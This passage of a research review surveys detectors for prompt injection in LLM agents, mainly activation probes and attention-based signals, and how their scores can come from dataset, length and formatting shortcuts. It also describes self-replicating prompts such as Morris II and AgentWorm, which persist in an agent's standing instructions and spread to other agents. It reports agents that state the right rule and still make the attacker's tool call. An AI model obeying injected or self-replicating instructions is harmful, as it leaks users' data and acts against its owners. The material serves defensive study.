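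In their hardest test, the task area, the type of attack and the developer's instructions were all absent from the training data. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they picked the best layer using this same test. A defender would have to choose the layer using other data, and the best layer ranged from layer 2 of 32 in one Qwen model to layer 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3. The probes don't need much training data. For Qwen3-8B, 256 examples gave an AUROC of 0.909.

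The probes could detect injected instructions from a model's internals even when the model usually didn't follow them. GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's task in only 0.4% of the runs where it read an injected instruction, and its probe scored 0.95. Qwen3-8B did so in 24.1% of such runs, and its probe scored 0.98.

Dong and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict whether an injected instruction had appeared anywhere earlier in the run and whether the attack would eventually succeed. On held-out tests, AUROCs were 0.87 to 0.93 for earlier appearance and 0.83 to 0.89 for eventual success, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for exposure. Success is probably harder to predict because it also depends on what the agent does in later steps.

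An exposure probe may not detect the same thing in every model. Dong and colleagues wrote 128 statements, most of them about possible signs of an attack, and measured how strongly each model agreed with each statement at the start of its reasoning. They checked which answers best matched the probe's scores and the true labels. The general statement that a prompt injection risk was present was never the best match. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For the three models that obeyed least, it was the statement that injected instructions might be influencing what the model was about to do. These are correlations, so they don't establish what the probe relies on.

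Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in a base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that training a model to follow instructions is important for detection. But Dong and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 from base versions of two Qwen models. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Zou and colleagues counted errors at a fixed threshold instead of measuring AUROC.

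### Agents that recognise the risk and still act

To study why exposed agents still go wrong, Dong and colleagues took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injected instruction and the probe had flagged it. The turns came from difficult banking and travel tasks. GPT-5.4 read the agent's reasoning and action in each. In 47.0% of the turns, the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but failed to defend against it. In 30.9%, it never mentioned a risk in its reasoning. The agent recognised the danger and acted safely in only the remaining 22.1%.

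The 47.0% includes preparatory steps and other turns without a successful defence, as well as turns in which the agent carried out the attack. The paper's figures on final outcomes imply that about 29% of all the undefended turns belonged to runs in which the attack failed anyway. Even so, looking for signs of suspicion in an agent's written reasoning would be a poor test of whether the agent is safe.

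Dong and colleagues then used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score passes 0.5, the software begins the agent's reasoning with a short warning not to carry out tasks from tool outputs, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. In eight difficult settings, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 43.2% to 3.0% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The probe was useful mainly because it avoided unnecessary warnings on clean turns. Giving the warning at every turn stopped about as many attacks but interfered more with ordinary work. Qwen3-8B completed 54% of clean tasks with the constant warning, 69% when the probe triggered it, and 66% with no defence.

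Attaching a fixed reminder to every tool output is much simpler than using the probe, and it worked almost as well on some models. On Qwen3.5-27B, the reminder cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0.1%, and the model did about as well on clean tasks as it did with the probe. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate was still 18.2% with the reminder, so the probe was far more useful on that model.

Dong and colleagues examined 108 runs in which the attack succeeded even after the warning. In a recurring pattern, the agent stated the right rule in its reasoning and then made the attacker's tool call anyway. For actions such as payments, having the software block the call or ask the user when the probe raises an alarm would be safer than relying on the agent's reasoning.

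### Before and after the tool call

Dong and colleagues found the exposure signal strongest around the start of the agent's turn, right after the tool output. With Qwen3-8B, the best AUROC was 0.98 there, 0.94 after the agent had finished reasoning and 0.79 after it had written its tool call. With Qwen3.5-9B, the values were 0.94, 0.84 and 0.71.

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (April 2026), Zhu, Dong and colleagues reported a similar drop for probes meant to detect hijacked agents. They compared activations at the tool-input position, where the tool's output enters the prompt, with those at the function-call position, where the agent commits to using a tool. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe for Qwen3-14B caught 97% of hijacked cases at the tool input and 53% at the function call. The rates were 100% and 87% for Qwen2.5-14B, and 99% and 67% for Llama-3-8B.

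A simpler method, which measures how closely an activation aligns with an average "hijacked" direction, gave the opposite result on Llama-3-8B, catching 37% at the tool input and 70% at the function call. The advantage of the earlier position may therefore depend on the kind of detector.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that software can stop a hijacked agent before it commits to a harmful action. But the probes may be detecting whether the text contains an injected instruction rather than whether the model obeyed it. Without a defence, the attacks hijacked 82 to 100% of the runs, depending on the model. Llama-3-8B was hijacked every time, so its uncompromised examples can't be attacks that it resisted, and a probe could separate them from the compromised ones just by detecting an injected instruction.

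This would also explain why the signal weakened towards the function call. A sign of obedience should grow as the agent gets closer to acting, while information about the text it has just read could easily fade as it writes something else. Zhu and colleagues also trained and tested their probes on the same set of banking tasks, so their results don't show how well the probes would work on other tasks.

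### Stopping an action or quarantining a text

A company that runs one agent mainly needs to prevent it from acting on injected instructions. Gupta and Tembey recommend measuring as close as possible to the event the defender wants to prevent, which here favours Attention Tracker or the exposure probe. Missing an injection that the agent ignores does little harm, but an alarm about it can interrupt legitimate work.

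But a sign that a model obeyed an injection applies only to that model and task. If an agent saves contaminated text to a shared folder or forwards it to a colleague's assistant, a different model will read it while doing a different task. Injections succeeded 0.4% of the time against GLM-5.2 and 24.1% against Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, so an instruction that GLM-5.2 ignores could well divert Qwen3-8B. To quarantine text before another agent reads it, a defender needs to detect any injection it contains, including those that had no effect on the first model.

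PIShield detects those ineffective injections better than Attention Tracker, with AUROCs of 0.898 and 0.980 compared with 0.691 and 0.636. But a quarantine also has to catch effective injections, and on Qwen the adapted PIShield scored only 0.637 on those. None of the five signals reached 0.9 on both groups of attacks for either model.

A defender could run two detectors and respond differently to each. An alarm from Attention Tracker could stop the agent's next action, while an alarm from PIShield could keep the text away from other agents until someone checks it. If each detector had a 1% false positive rate, at most 2% of clean texts would trigger at least one alarm. Gupta and Tembey didn't test combinations or report recall at a low false positive rate, so their results don't show how many attacks a pair would catch.

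Detecting exposure is more practical than detecting obedience when the working model is closed. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the records of other models' runs, and a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations detected exposure about as well as those models' own probes. An operator could therefore run a small open-weight model beside a closed agent and use the small model's activations to detect whether the agent had just received an injected instruction, though not whether it was about to obey.

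Developers have already built monitors that use internal activations to detect requests on harmful topics. Dong and colleagues cite OpenAI's activation classifier, which appears in the system card for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier. An injected instruction to forward a document or change a meeting may not involve a harmful topic, so a monitor trained to detect such topics could easily miss it.

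## What activation probes learn, tested on unseen datasets

Dong and colleagues trained exposure probes that had AUROCs of at least 0.93 on AgentDojo tasks and attack types left out of training. But AgentDojo builds all its test cases in much the same way, so those scores don't show how a probe would do on text from another source. A linear probe uses any difference between its clean and contaminated examples, and one of the easiest to find is which dataset a text came from.

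### Random splits and leave-one-dataset-out testing

Researchers usually assemble training data from several public datasets. The clean texts might be emails from the Enron archive, and the contaminated ones might be submissions to the LLMail-Inject competition. If the researchers shuffle everything and set aside a fifth for testing, both the training and test sets contain texts from both sources. A probe that has learned to tell Enron emails from competition emails will do very well on the test, even if it has learned nothing about injected instructions.

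Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. For each dataset, researchers train a probe on all the others and test it on the one left out.

Suppose there are three datasets of 100 texts each. The first contains clean news articles. The second contains contaminated emails, all beginning with "Subject:". The third contains support tickets, half clean and half contaminated, and every contaminated ticket includes the phrase "system note". A probe trained on a random sample of all three can learn to flag any text with "Subject:" or "system note" and so classify all 300 texts correctly.

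With the news articles left out, a probe trained on the other two datasets learns the same rule and correctly passes all 100 articles. With the emails left out, the probe learns to detect only "system note", which appears in none of the emails, so it misses all 100. With the tickets left out, the probe learns to detect only "Subject:" and passes every ticket, which is correct for 50 of them. In total, 150 of the 300 classifications are correct, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

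### The gap on 18 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to probes for malicious prompts, a category that includes harmful requests and jailbreaks as well as injected instructions. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for the test, leaving 17. Six of these contained only malicious texts and five only benign ones, so any feature that identified one of these 11 datasets also predicted the label of its texts.

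The main probe was a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary random splits but fell to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four models, this gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165 and was largest for the smallest model.

Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the accuracy of a probe trained on the same dataset with that of a probe trained without it.

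| Dataset | Dataset included in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav, mixed injections and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire, mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron, clean emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset, mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard, mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% |

For Enron, the share of clean emails flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Performance on SafeGuard barely fell, so the average gap is a poor guide to any one dataset. The results also depended on the model. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

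Fomin also ran a stricter test that left BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject all out of the training data. Accuracy on the three was 61.6%, compared with 62.3% when only the dataset being tested was left out, so training on other examples of indirect injection hardly helped. If the probe had learned something general about indirect injection from two of these datasets, it should have done noticeably better on the third.

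A probe that performs much worse on unseen datasets than on its training datasets can still be more useful than the alternatives. At a 3.0% false positive rate, the probe caught 60% of the indirect injections in datasets it had never seen, while LlamaGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 27%. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, however, the probe caught 21%, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37%.

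### Features that mark a dataset

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, using the same model's internals. It was right 89% of the time with ordinary activations and 97% with features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. People can often work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most.

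To find features that depended on one dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe, w, with its weight when dataset i was left out, w₍₋ᵢ₎:

retention = the smallest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all datasets i

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.03. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it falls to 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

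Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts mainly identified a dataset, as email formatting can identify Enron, and did little to separate malicious from benign texts overall. The other six were much more active on malicious texts, so they looked like real signs of an attack, but they lost most of their weight when one dataset was left out of training. Most of the shortcuts came from datasets with a single label, including six from Mosscap and three from LLMail-Inject.

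These features alone do not seem to cause the gap, since removing all 14 left held-out performance almost unchanged and other features took their place. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset. Held-out accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail-Inject, fell by 34 on InjecAgent and fell by about 2 overall. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about the dataset and the attack therefore seems to overlap in the activations, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried improved overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

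### Sentence patterns and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied what probes for harmful requests learn. Their classifiers were more than 98% accurate on random splits, but caught 0% to 43% of malicious requests from two unseen datasets, depending on the model and training data.

The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each malicious request but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o rewrote the harmless requests in a different style, accuracy rose to 83 to 100%. The probes had evidently learned to associate certain sentence patterns with harm. They also flagged 40 to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

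Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words, did nearly as well as the probes on the random splits. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that probes also rely on surface patterns. The result shows that counting words is enough to do well on the random splits, but the probes could have reached a similar score in a different way. The test with rewritten sentences is better evidence of what the probes rely on.

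Harmful requests differ from injected instructions, because even a harmless instruction can be an injection if it diverts the model. But the result is still a reason to worry about injection probes, since an ordinary email can contain the same kinds of sentences as an attack.

### Near-total failures on 29 datasets

Leave-one-dataset-out testing on a larger collection gave similar results. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) compared five probe designs on Llama-3.1-8B, using 29 datasets with 168,440 texts. The simplest probe, which reads only the last token of the user's message, had an AUROC of 0.998 on random splits but averaged 0.814 on left-out datasets. The best average on left-out datasets, 0.918, came from a probe that reads every token and learns how much weight to give each. These averages cover only the seven datasets that contain both malicious and benign texts,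 because AUROC requires both.

The probes failed almost completely on some of the other datasets at the default threshold of 0.5. The table compares the simplest design with the one with the best average.

| Left-out dataset | Measure | Last token only | All tokens, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-MT, tool-use conversations | Clean texts flagged | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| xLAM, tool-use requests | Clean texts flagged | 92.7% | 0.5% |
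| Enron, emails | Clean texts flagged | 25.5% | 34.9% |
| InjecAgent, injections in tool outputs | Attacks caught | 100% | 56.1% |
| LLMail-Inject, injections in emails | Attacks caught | 79.0% | 22.7% |

The probe design with the best average AUROC caught far fewer of the attacks in InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject. A defender who chose a probe by average AUROC would therefore get one that is worse at catching injections in tool outputs and emails, at least at this threshold. Results also varied much more between datasets than between designs.

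### The effect of ordinary typing errors

David and colleagues also added an average of 3.3 small errors to each message, such as a letter from a neighbouring key or the wrong punctuation. The last-token probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

The errors mostly did not change how the language models themselves interpreted the prompts. Another model judged three models' answers to prompts with and without errors, including some with far more errors. In 94.6% of the pairs, it found that the model had interpreted both prompts as the same request.

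The typos harmed the probe's performance more because it takes its only reading at the end of the message, and several of them were close to that point. A typo rotates the activation vector at its own token by about 50 degrees on average, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

If this explanation is right, reading other tokens should help. Probes that read every token lost at most 0.5 points of recall. But they lost 4 to 17 points, depending on the probe's design, when the researchers spread typos through the whole message.

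Another remedy keeps the simple probe and appends a neutral passage of about 30 tokens after the message. The probe reads the activations at the end of the passage, and the software then discards the passage so that it can't affect the model's answer. With a probe trained at this position, the same errors caused a loss of only 0.6 points. Training the original probe on messages with typos instead left a loss of 3.7 points. The neutral passage also raised average recall on left-out datasets from 38.9% to 47.2% at a 1% false positive rate.

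### Scores that position and length can explain

Shortcuts can also exist within a single dataset, so testing on unseen datasets won't reveal all of them. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a model that operates web pages from screenshots and text. They replayed 80 recorded tasks, inserted an attack at one step of each, and kept 20 tasks for testing. A probe distinguished screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones at an AUROC of 0.998.

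The clean screenshots had no banner, so the probe might have learned only to detect a banner. To check, Li and colleagues replaced the malicious text with gibberish of the same length, position, font and colour. The probe could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of banner, and the 95% interval included 0.5. With only 20 cases of each kind, though, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

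For attacks in text, a classifier trained on four numbers had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for probes on the model's activations. The numbers were the step, the length of the task, the length of the prompt and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last number is enough to separate the prompts because it is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every contaminated one, but a defender who already had the clean version wouldn't need a detector. Although the result doesn't show that the probes relied on length, it does show that a classifier can pass the test without examining the content.

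Li and colleagues conclude that such results are evidence that a probe separates clean steps from this kind of attack in this dataset. The results are not evidence that the probe detects malicious content, or that it ignores content.

### Training on matched clean examples

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found a similar problem in text agents, including with Dong and colleagues' method. That method takes its clean examples from other moments in runs that contain an attack, so clean and contaminated moments tend to differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read.

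A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on AgentDojo, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. To test the probes more strictly, the researchers compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injected instruction. They also replaced the attack with two kinds of harmless text: a notice formatted like the attack, and an instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

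They then retrained the probes on clean examples that included clean twins and harmless notices, but not the instructions to human readers. The table gives medians over six open-weight models at the default threshold. "New" means that the probe was not trained on the application. For example, a probe trained on banking and chat was tested on travel and office work.

| Harmless text flagged | Standard probe, seen | Retrained probe, seen | Standard probe, new | Retrained probe, new |
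|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The standard probes had learned something about injections, since their AUROC against clean twins was still 0.87 in seen applications. But Dong and colleagues' high scores now look like weaker evidence that a probe can recognise an injected instruction, because position and length may have contributed to them.

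The two additions to the training data fixed different shortcuts. In seen applications, adding only the clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but cut those on formatted notices only from 96% to 89%. Adding only the notices cut false alarms on notices to 12%. The improvement therefore came from the training examples, not from a more sophisticated classifier.

The retrained probe's results are the best evidence so far that a probe can handle benign text containing instructions. It still flagged 15 to 33% of the harmless instructions, but Kale and Vishwanath intend it only as a first filter that sends suspicious text to a slower check. TaskTracker flagged only 4 to 6% of real Enron emails, but most of those emails probably contained no direct instructions, while all of these test cases did.

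The retrained probe caught attacks less reliably in new applications. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, it caught a median of 95% of successful attacks in seen applications and 82% in new ones. The standard probe caught 79% in seen applications and 80% in new ones. When both probes were allowed the same false alarm rate on clean twins, the retrained probe did clearly better in new applications on two models but slightly worse on two others.

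*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also removes formatting as a clue, but by placing both a harmful and a harmless request in each of 65 wrappers taken from injection benchmarks. A probe must then rely on the request itself. But it may learn to detect harm instead of diversion from the user's task, and so miss an injected request to forward a routine document.

### Asking the model to classify the text

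A defender can also change what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction asking the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The model never writes this response. The probe reads the activation at the end of the added instruction, and the software then discards the instruction, as in the typo study.

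The tests covered three open-weight models and 13 datasets, nine with malicious texts, leaving out one dataset at a time. The suffix raised average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where one point is 0.01. It helped in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, and it helped most where the original probe was weakest.

Asking the model to sort inputs into classes called "A" and "B" worked almost as well by this measure, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. The request to classify therefore seems to matter more for ranking than the class names. On Llama, a suffix that only asked the model to read carefully didn't help on average.

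The names mattered much more at a 1% false positive rate. On Llama, average recall rose from 31% to 51% with "malicious" and "benign", but fell to about 22% with "A" and "B". On Gemma, it rose from 18% to 42% with the descriptive names and to 35% with the letters. On Qwen, it rose about 4 points with either pair. Recall at such a strict threshold varies a lot between datasets, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

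These are useful gains for a small change, but they don't yet show that the method works for agents. All the datasets are chat-style prompts, mostly harmful requests, jailbreaks and direct injections. The comparison doesn't include BIPIA, InjecAgent, AgentDojo or LLMail-Inject, where earlier probes had some of their worst failures. David and Fomin acknowledge that extending the result to tool outputs is a conjecture. Their clean texts were also ordinary chat prompts, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on emails full of requests.

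### Ranking failures and shifted thresholds

A probe can have low accuracy on a new dataset because its threshold is wrong for that dataset or because its scores don't separate clean texts from contaminated ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. On one new dataset, the clean texts score 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and the contaminated ones score 0.85 and 0.90. The probe flags all five, but its AUROC is 1.0, and raising the threshold to 0.8 would classify them all correctly. On another dataset, the clean texts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the contaminated ones score 0.3 and 0.6. The AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold separates the two groups.

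Both problems occur in practice. The best threshold for Fomin's probe was 0.01 when deepset was left out and 0.73 when Jayavibhav was left out. The best threshold for BIPIA was also 0.01, but this is weak evidence of a shift, because 95% of the BIPIA texts are malicious and flagging nearly everything scores well. The probe's main problem on BIPIA was poor ranking, with an AUROC of 0.655, compared with 0.994 on SafeGuard.

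In the study of 29 datasets, the last-token probe caught 2.4% of BIPIA attacks and 0.5% of AgentDojo attacks, even after David and colleagues reset the threshold to flag 1% of each dataset's own clean texts. The AgentDojo figure is unreliable because only about 50 of the 5,000 texts were clean, so a single unusual one could push the threshold too high. Attention Tracker also ranked AgentDojo cases poorly, so resetting its threshold wouldn't have helped much either.

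Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probe is a clearer case of a shifted threshold. In new applications, it was better than the standard probe at ranking attacks without special formatting above their clean twins (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78). But at the default threshold it caught only 58% of these attacks, while the standard probe caught 95%, because the retrained probe's scores were lower overall.

A defender can correct such a shift by calibrating the probe's threshold, using only clean texts from the application it will monitor. If the defender sets the threshold so that the probe flags ten of 1,000 such texts, the actual false positive rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. The defender has to recalibrate when the application or its users change. The sample should also include the kinds of messages that are likely to trigger false positives, since the rate on security newsletters, for example,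 could be much higher than the 1% average.

A defender could stop the false alarms on APIGen-MT by raising the probe's threshold, but the probe might then miss more attacks. APIGen-MT contains no attacks, so measuring how many the probe would miss requires examples in the same format that contain injected instructions.

Poor ranking requires changing the probe, for example by using better-matched training examples, a different reading position or a classification suffix. Labelled examples from the defender's own application can also help, as they did when Abdelnabi and colleagues retrained TaskTracker on their private collection. The loss from typing errors also requires changing the probe, because better reading positions recovered most of that loss and a new threshold could not.

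## Self-replicating prompts as a test of generalisation

Probes for injected instructions often do much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Self-replicating prompts are a hard test of how well a detector generalises, because they can differ from its training examples in what they ask for, who sends them and how they are worded. Since 2024, researchers have built several such prompts and measured how they spread among agents in laboratory experiments.

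### Morris II and Prompt Infection

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II, a self-replicating prompt named after an internet worm of 1988. It targets email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These assistants store past emails, retrieve the most relevant ones when drafting a message, and add them to the model's prompt. If an assistant retrieves a contaminated email, the model copies the injected instruction into the draft, along with private details from other emails. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and the cycle can start again.

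The researchers built a mailbox of 100 emails for each of 20 Enron employees. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20 emails in the prompt, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts both copied the instruction and leaked data, so the instruction spread to roughly one new assistant for every five emails. The spread depended heavily on whether the assistant retrieved the contaminated email. In one test, the retrieval rate ranged from 19.5% to 77.1% depending only on the harmless text at the start of the email.

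They also simulated chains of 20 assistants in which retrieval always succeeded. The model copied the instruction and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th assistant, but only 40 to 80% of the time by the 20th. These rates count only exact copies, so they leave out any reworded copies that still worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, and notes that nobody observed it spreading through public email.

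Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied agents that pass work down a line, for example from a document reader to a summariser to a writer. They compared a self-replicating prompt with an ordinary injection that only told the first agent to relay a command. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the ordinary injection rarely got past two agents, while the self-replicating one went further. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o when all agents shared the full message history. For data theft in longer lines, the ordinary injection did slightly better, perhaps because having to copy the prompt gave each agent more chances to make a mistake.

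In a second experiment, 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked to one another in random pairs. Starting from one agent, the prompt reached all 10 in about five turns and all 50 in about 11. It spread this far only when the agents' memory system rated it important, and otherwise died out after three turns.

### AgentWorm and the cross-platform study

Morris II and Prompt Infection ran on simple applications that the researchers had written themselves. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used unmodified OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent that can execute commands, edit files and chat on messaging platforms. The paper's prompt, first described in March 2026, gets an agent to save the prompt among its own standing instructions. The prompt then takes effect at every restart and makes the agent pass it on in shared channels.

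The tests ran on an isolated network and covered five models, three routes of infection and three harmful goals, with 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in total. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instruction, carried out its harmful part after a restart and passed the instruction on. The success rate was 63% overall and ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Infection through a third-party add-on succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

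The infected agent could make up to three attempts per trial, and the extra attempts raised success rates by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. No agent removed the instruction after saving it. In a separate set of 90 trials, the instruction always remained after five restarts.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent frameworks, withholding their names while the developers worked on fixes. Agents in these frameworks run on a schedule and reread their notes, so they can follow a saved instruction without anyone sending a new message. In each framework, one message led to a chain of three infected agents with no further human action. A fourth chain of the same length crossed from one framework to another.

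Both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials. The result shows that a prompt can cross between frameworks but gives little idea of how often it would. The OpenClaw results give a better idea of frequency, though Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages compete for the agent's attention and people may notice odd requests.

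### What differs from an ordinary injection

None of these four studies tested known-answer detection, an attention detector or an activation probe on its prompts. A brief search found no such test elsewhere. Any prediction of how these detectors would perform on such prompts has to come from how they work and how they performed on ordinary injections.

The most obvious difference is that a self-replicating prompt contains an extra instruction to copy the prompt. The model can follow or refuse this instruction, and it can leave visible evidence in the output.

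Self-replicating prompts also differ in who sends them. Most detectors were trained on injected instructions in web pages, tool outputs and strangers' emails, but after the first infection, the instruction comes from a colleague's agent or from the agent's own files. Agents that work together give one another legitimate instructions constantly, so an instruction in such a message is weak evidence of an attack. In one of Zha and Wang's tests, an agent with few permissions passed the prompt to one that could run commands, and the second agent acted on it.

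The wording may also change at each step. When AgentWorm spread by direct message, the model had to write the instruction out again, and the copies gradually became vaguer and less authoritative. Web pages and add-ons avoided this because the infected agent only had to point to a fixed source. Chains of up to five steps averaged 3.0 steps for direct messages, 4.1 for web pages and 4.8 for add-ons. Lee and Tiwari also recorded incomplete copies, more often with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4o.

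Rewording therefore hurts the attacker as well as the detector. A fifth-generation copy may look unlike anything in the detector's training data, but it may also be too vague for the next agent to follow. No published result shows which happens first. Zha and Wang report that they could optimise prompts to keep more of their purpose through summarising and paraphrasing, but they give no figures.

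### What each signal should register

Everything in this part is inference.

In known-answer detection, a forceful demand to copy should displace the secret key as effectively as any other injected task would. A reworded copy may not, because the check has missed mild injections more often than forceful ones. The check also works best when the attacker's task is unrelated to repeating text. Self-replicating prompts ask the model to repeat text, so more of them may influence the model without removing the key from its output. False alarms would probably be common too, since DataSentinel flagged most clean emails in *LongPIBench* and messages between agents contain even more instructions.

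Attention Tracker did better on attacks that models obeyed, which are the ones that spread. A model also has to attend to a passage to copy it. But the detector measures attention only once, before the first word of output. In Morris II, the assistant wrote an ordinary reply first and added the copy afterwards, so part of the shift in attention may come too late to affect the score. The length of the prompt is another problem, because the assistant's prompt held 10 to 100 emails in the tests and only one was contaminated.

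TaskTracker seems to detect requests made to the model, and a self-replicating prompt's instruction to copy itself is such a request. The unfamiliar setting is more worrying than the instruction, because new kinds of documents have reduced TaskTracker's performance more than new kinds of instructions have, and a chat between agents looks nothing like the encyclopedic passages it was trained on.

The exposure probe was trained on agents at work, which is closer to this setting. It should respond when an infected message arrives in a tool output, even if the agent does nothing with it, which would help with quarantine. But in Kale and Vishwanath's tests, the standard version flagged most harmless instructions meant for human readers. Delegating agents constantly send each other harmless instructions, so only a version retrained on such messages is likely to be usable.

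PIShield and the Jacobian lens did worse on attacks that models obeyed. This weakness matters for self-replicating prompts, which spread only when a model obeys them. Zhang and colleagues phrased their prompts like routine set-up work, and in one published example the agent's reasoning treated the request as a legitimate update, so these two detectors might find little sign of a conflict.

Role projections would probably show that a peer's message resembles a user's request, but they would show the same for a legitimate request from that peer. On their own, they would therefore mostly detect delegation.

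### Instructions saved in trusted files

All these detectors rely on a distinction between trusted and external text. Morris II preserves that distinction, because the stored emails are still external text when the assistant retrieves them. AgentWorm removes it by placing the injected instruction among the agent's standing instructions, which OpenClaw loads into the system prompt at every start without checking where they came from. The injected instruction therefore has the same authority as the owner's.

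Attention Tracker could then give the wrong result. Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its weight on the owner's instructions, 0.4 on the injected one and 0.2 on a harmless email. If the injected instruction is in external text, the focus score is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If it is in the standing instructions, its weight counts as attention to trusted text and the score rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, even though the model is equally diverted.

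If both of TaskTracker's prompts include the standing instructions, an instruction injected there affects both activations, and the subtraction removes much of its effect. The exposure probe learned to detect injections only in the latest tool output, so it may well miss one in the standing instructions. A defender could run PIShield or known-answer detection on the whole file of standing instructions, but even a clean file contains instructions, so it might be flagged too.

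The best time to check is before the agent saves anything, because the proposed change is still a separate piece of text and the software can identify which message led to it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this check, but they tested three other kinds of defence on four of the models.

Adding security rules to the agent's files reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55% when the rules were general and to 37% when they specifically forbade such changes. When the rules failed, the model often gave the rule and the injected instruction equal weight because both were in the same file, and followed the more concrete one. Restricting shell commands stopped the harmful action in every trial, but agents still saved the instruction in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, so an operator who checked only for harmful actions would miss these agents.

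The third defence runs the agent's tools in a sandbox and discards any changes to the standing instructions when the session ends, so the worm could never establish itself. None of the 50 published configurations that came from backups or active deployments had this defence switched on. The study doesn't measure how much the sandbox interferes with an agent's legitimate changes to its own files.

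### Looking for the copy

Cohen and colleagues' own detector, the Virtual Donkey, compares the draft with each email in the prompt instead of using the model's internal state. If the model has copied an instruction, the draft will share a long stretch of text with one of those emails.

The detector measures the overlap in three ways. BLEU counts shared word sequences, METEOR also allows partial matches, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For each measure, the detector keeps the highest score across the emails and passes the three numbers to a logistic regression. It doesn't need an extra language model run or access to the working model's internals.

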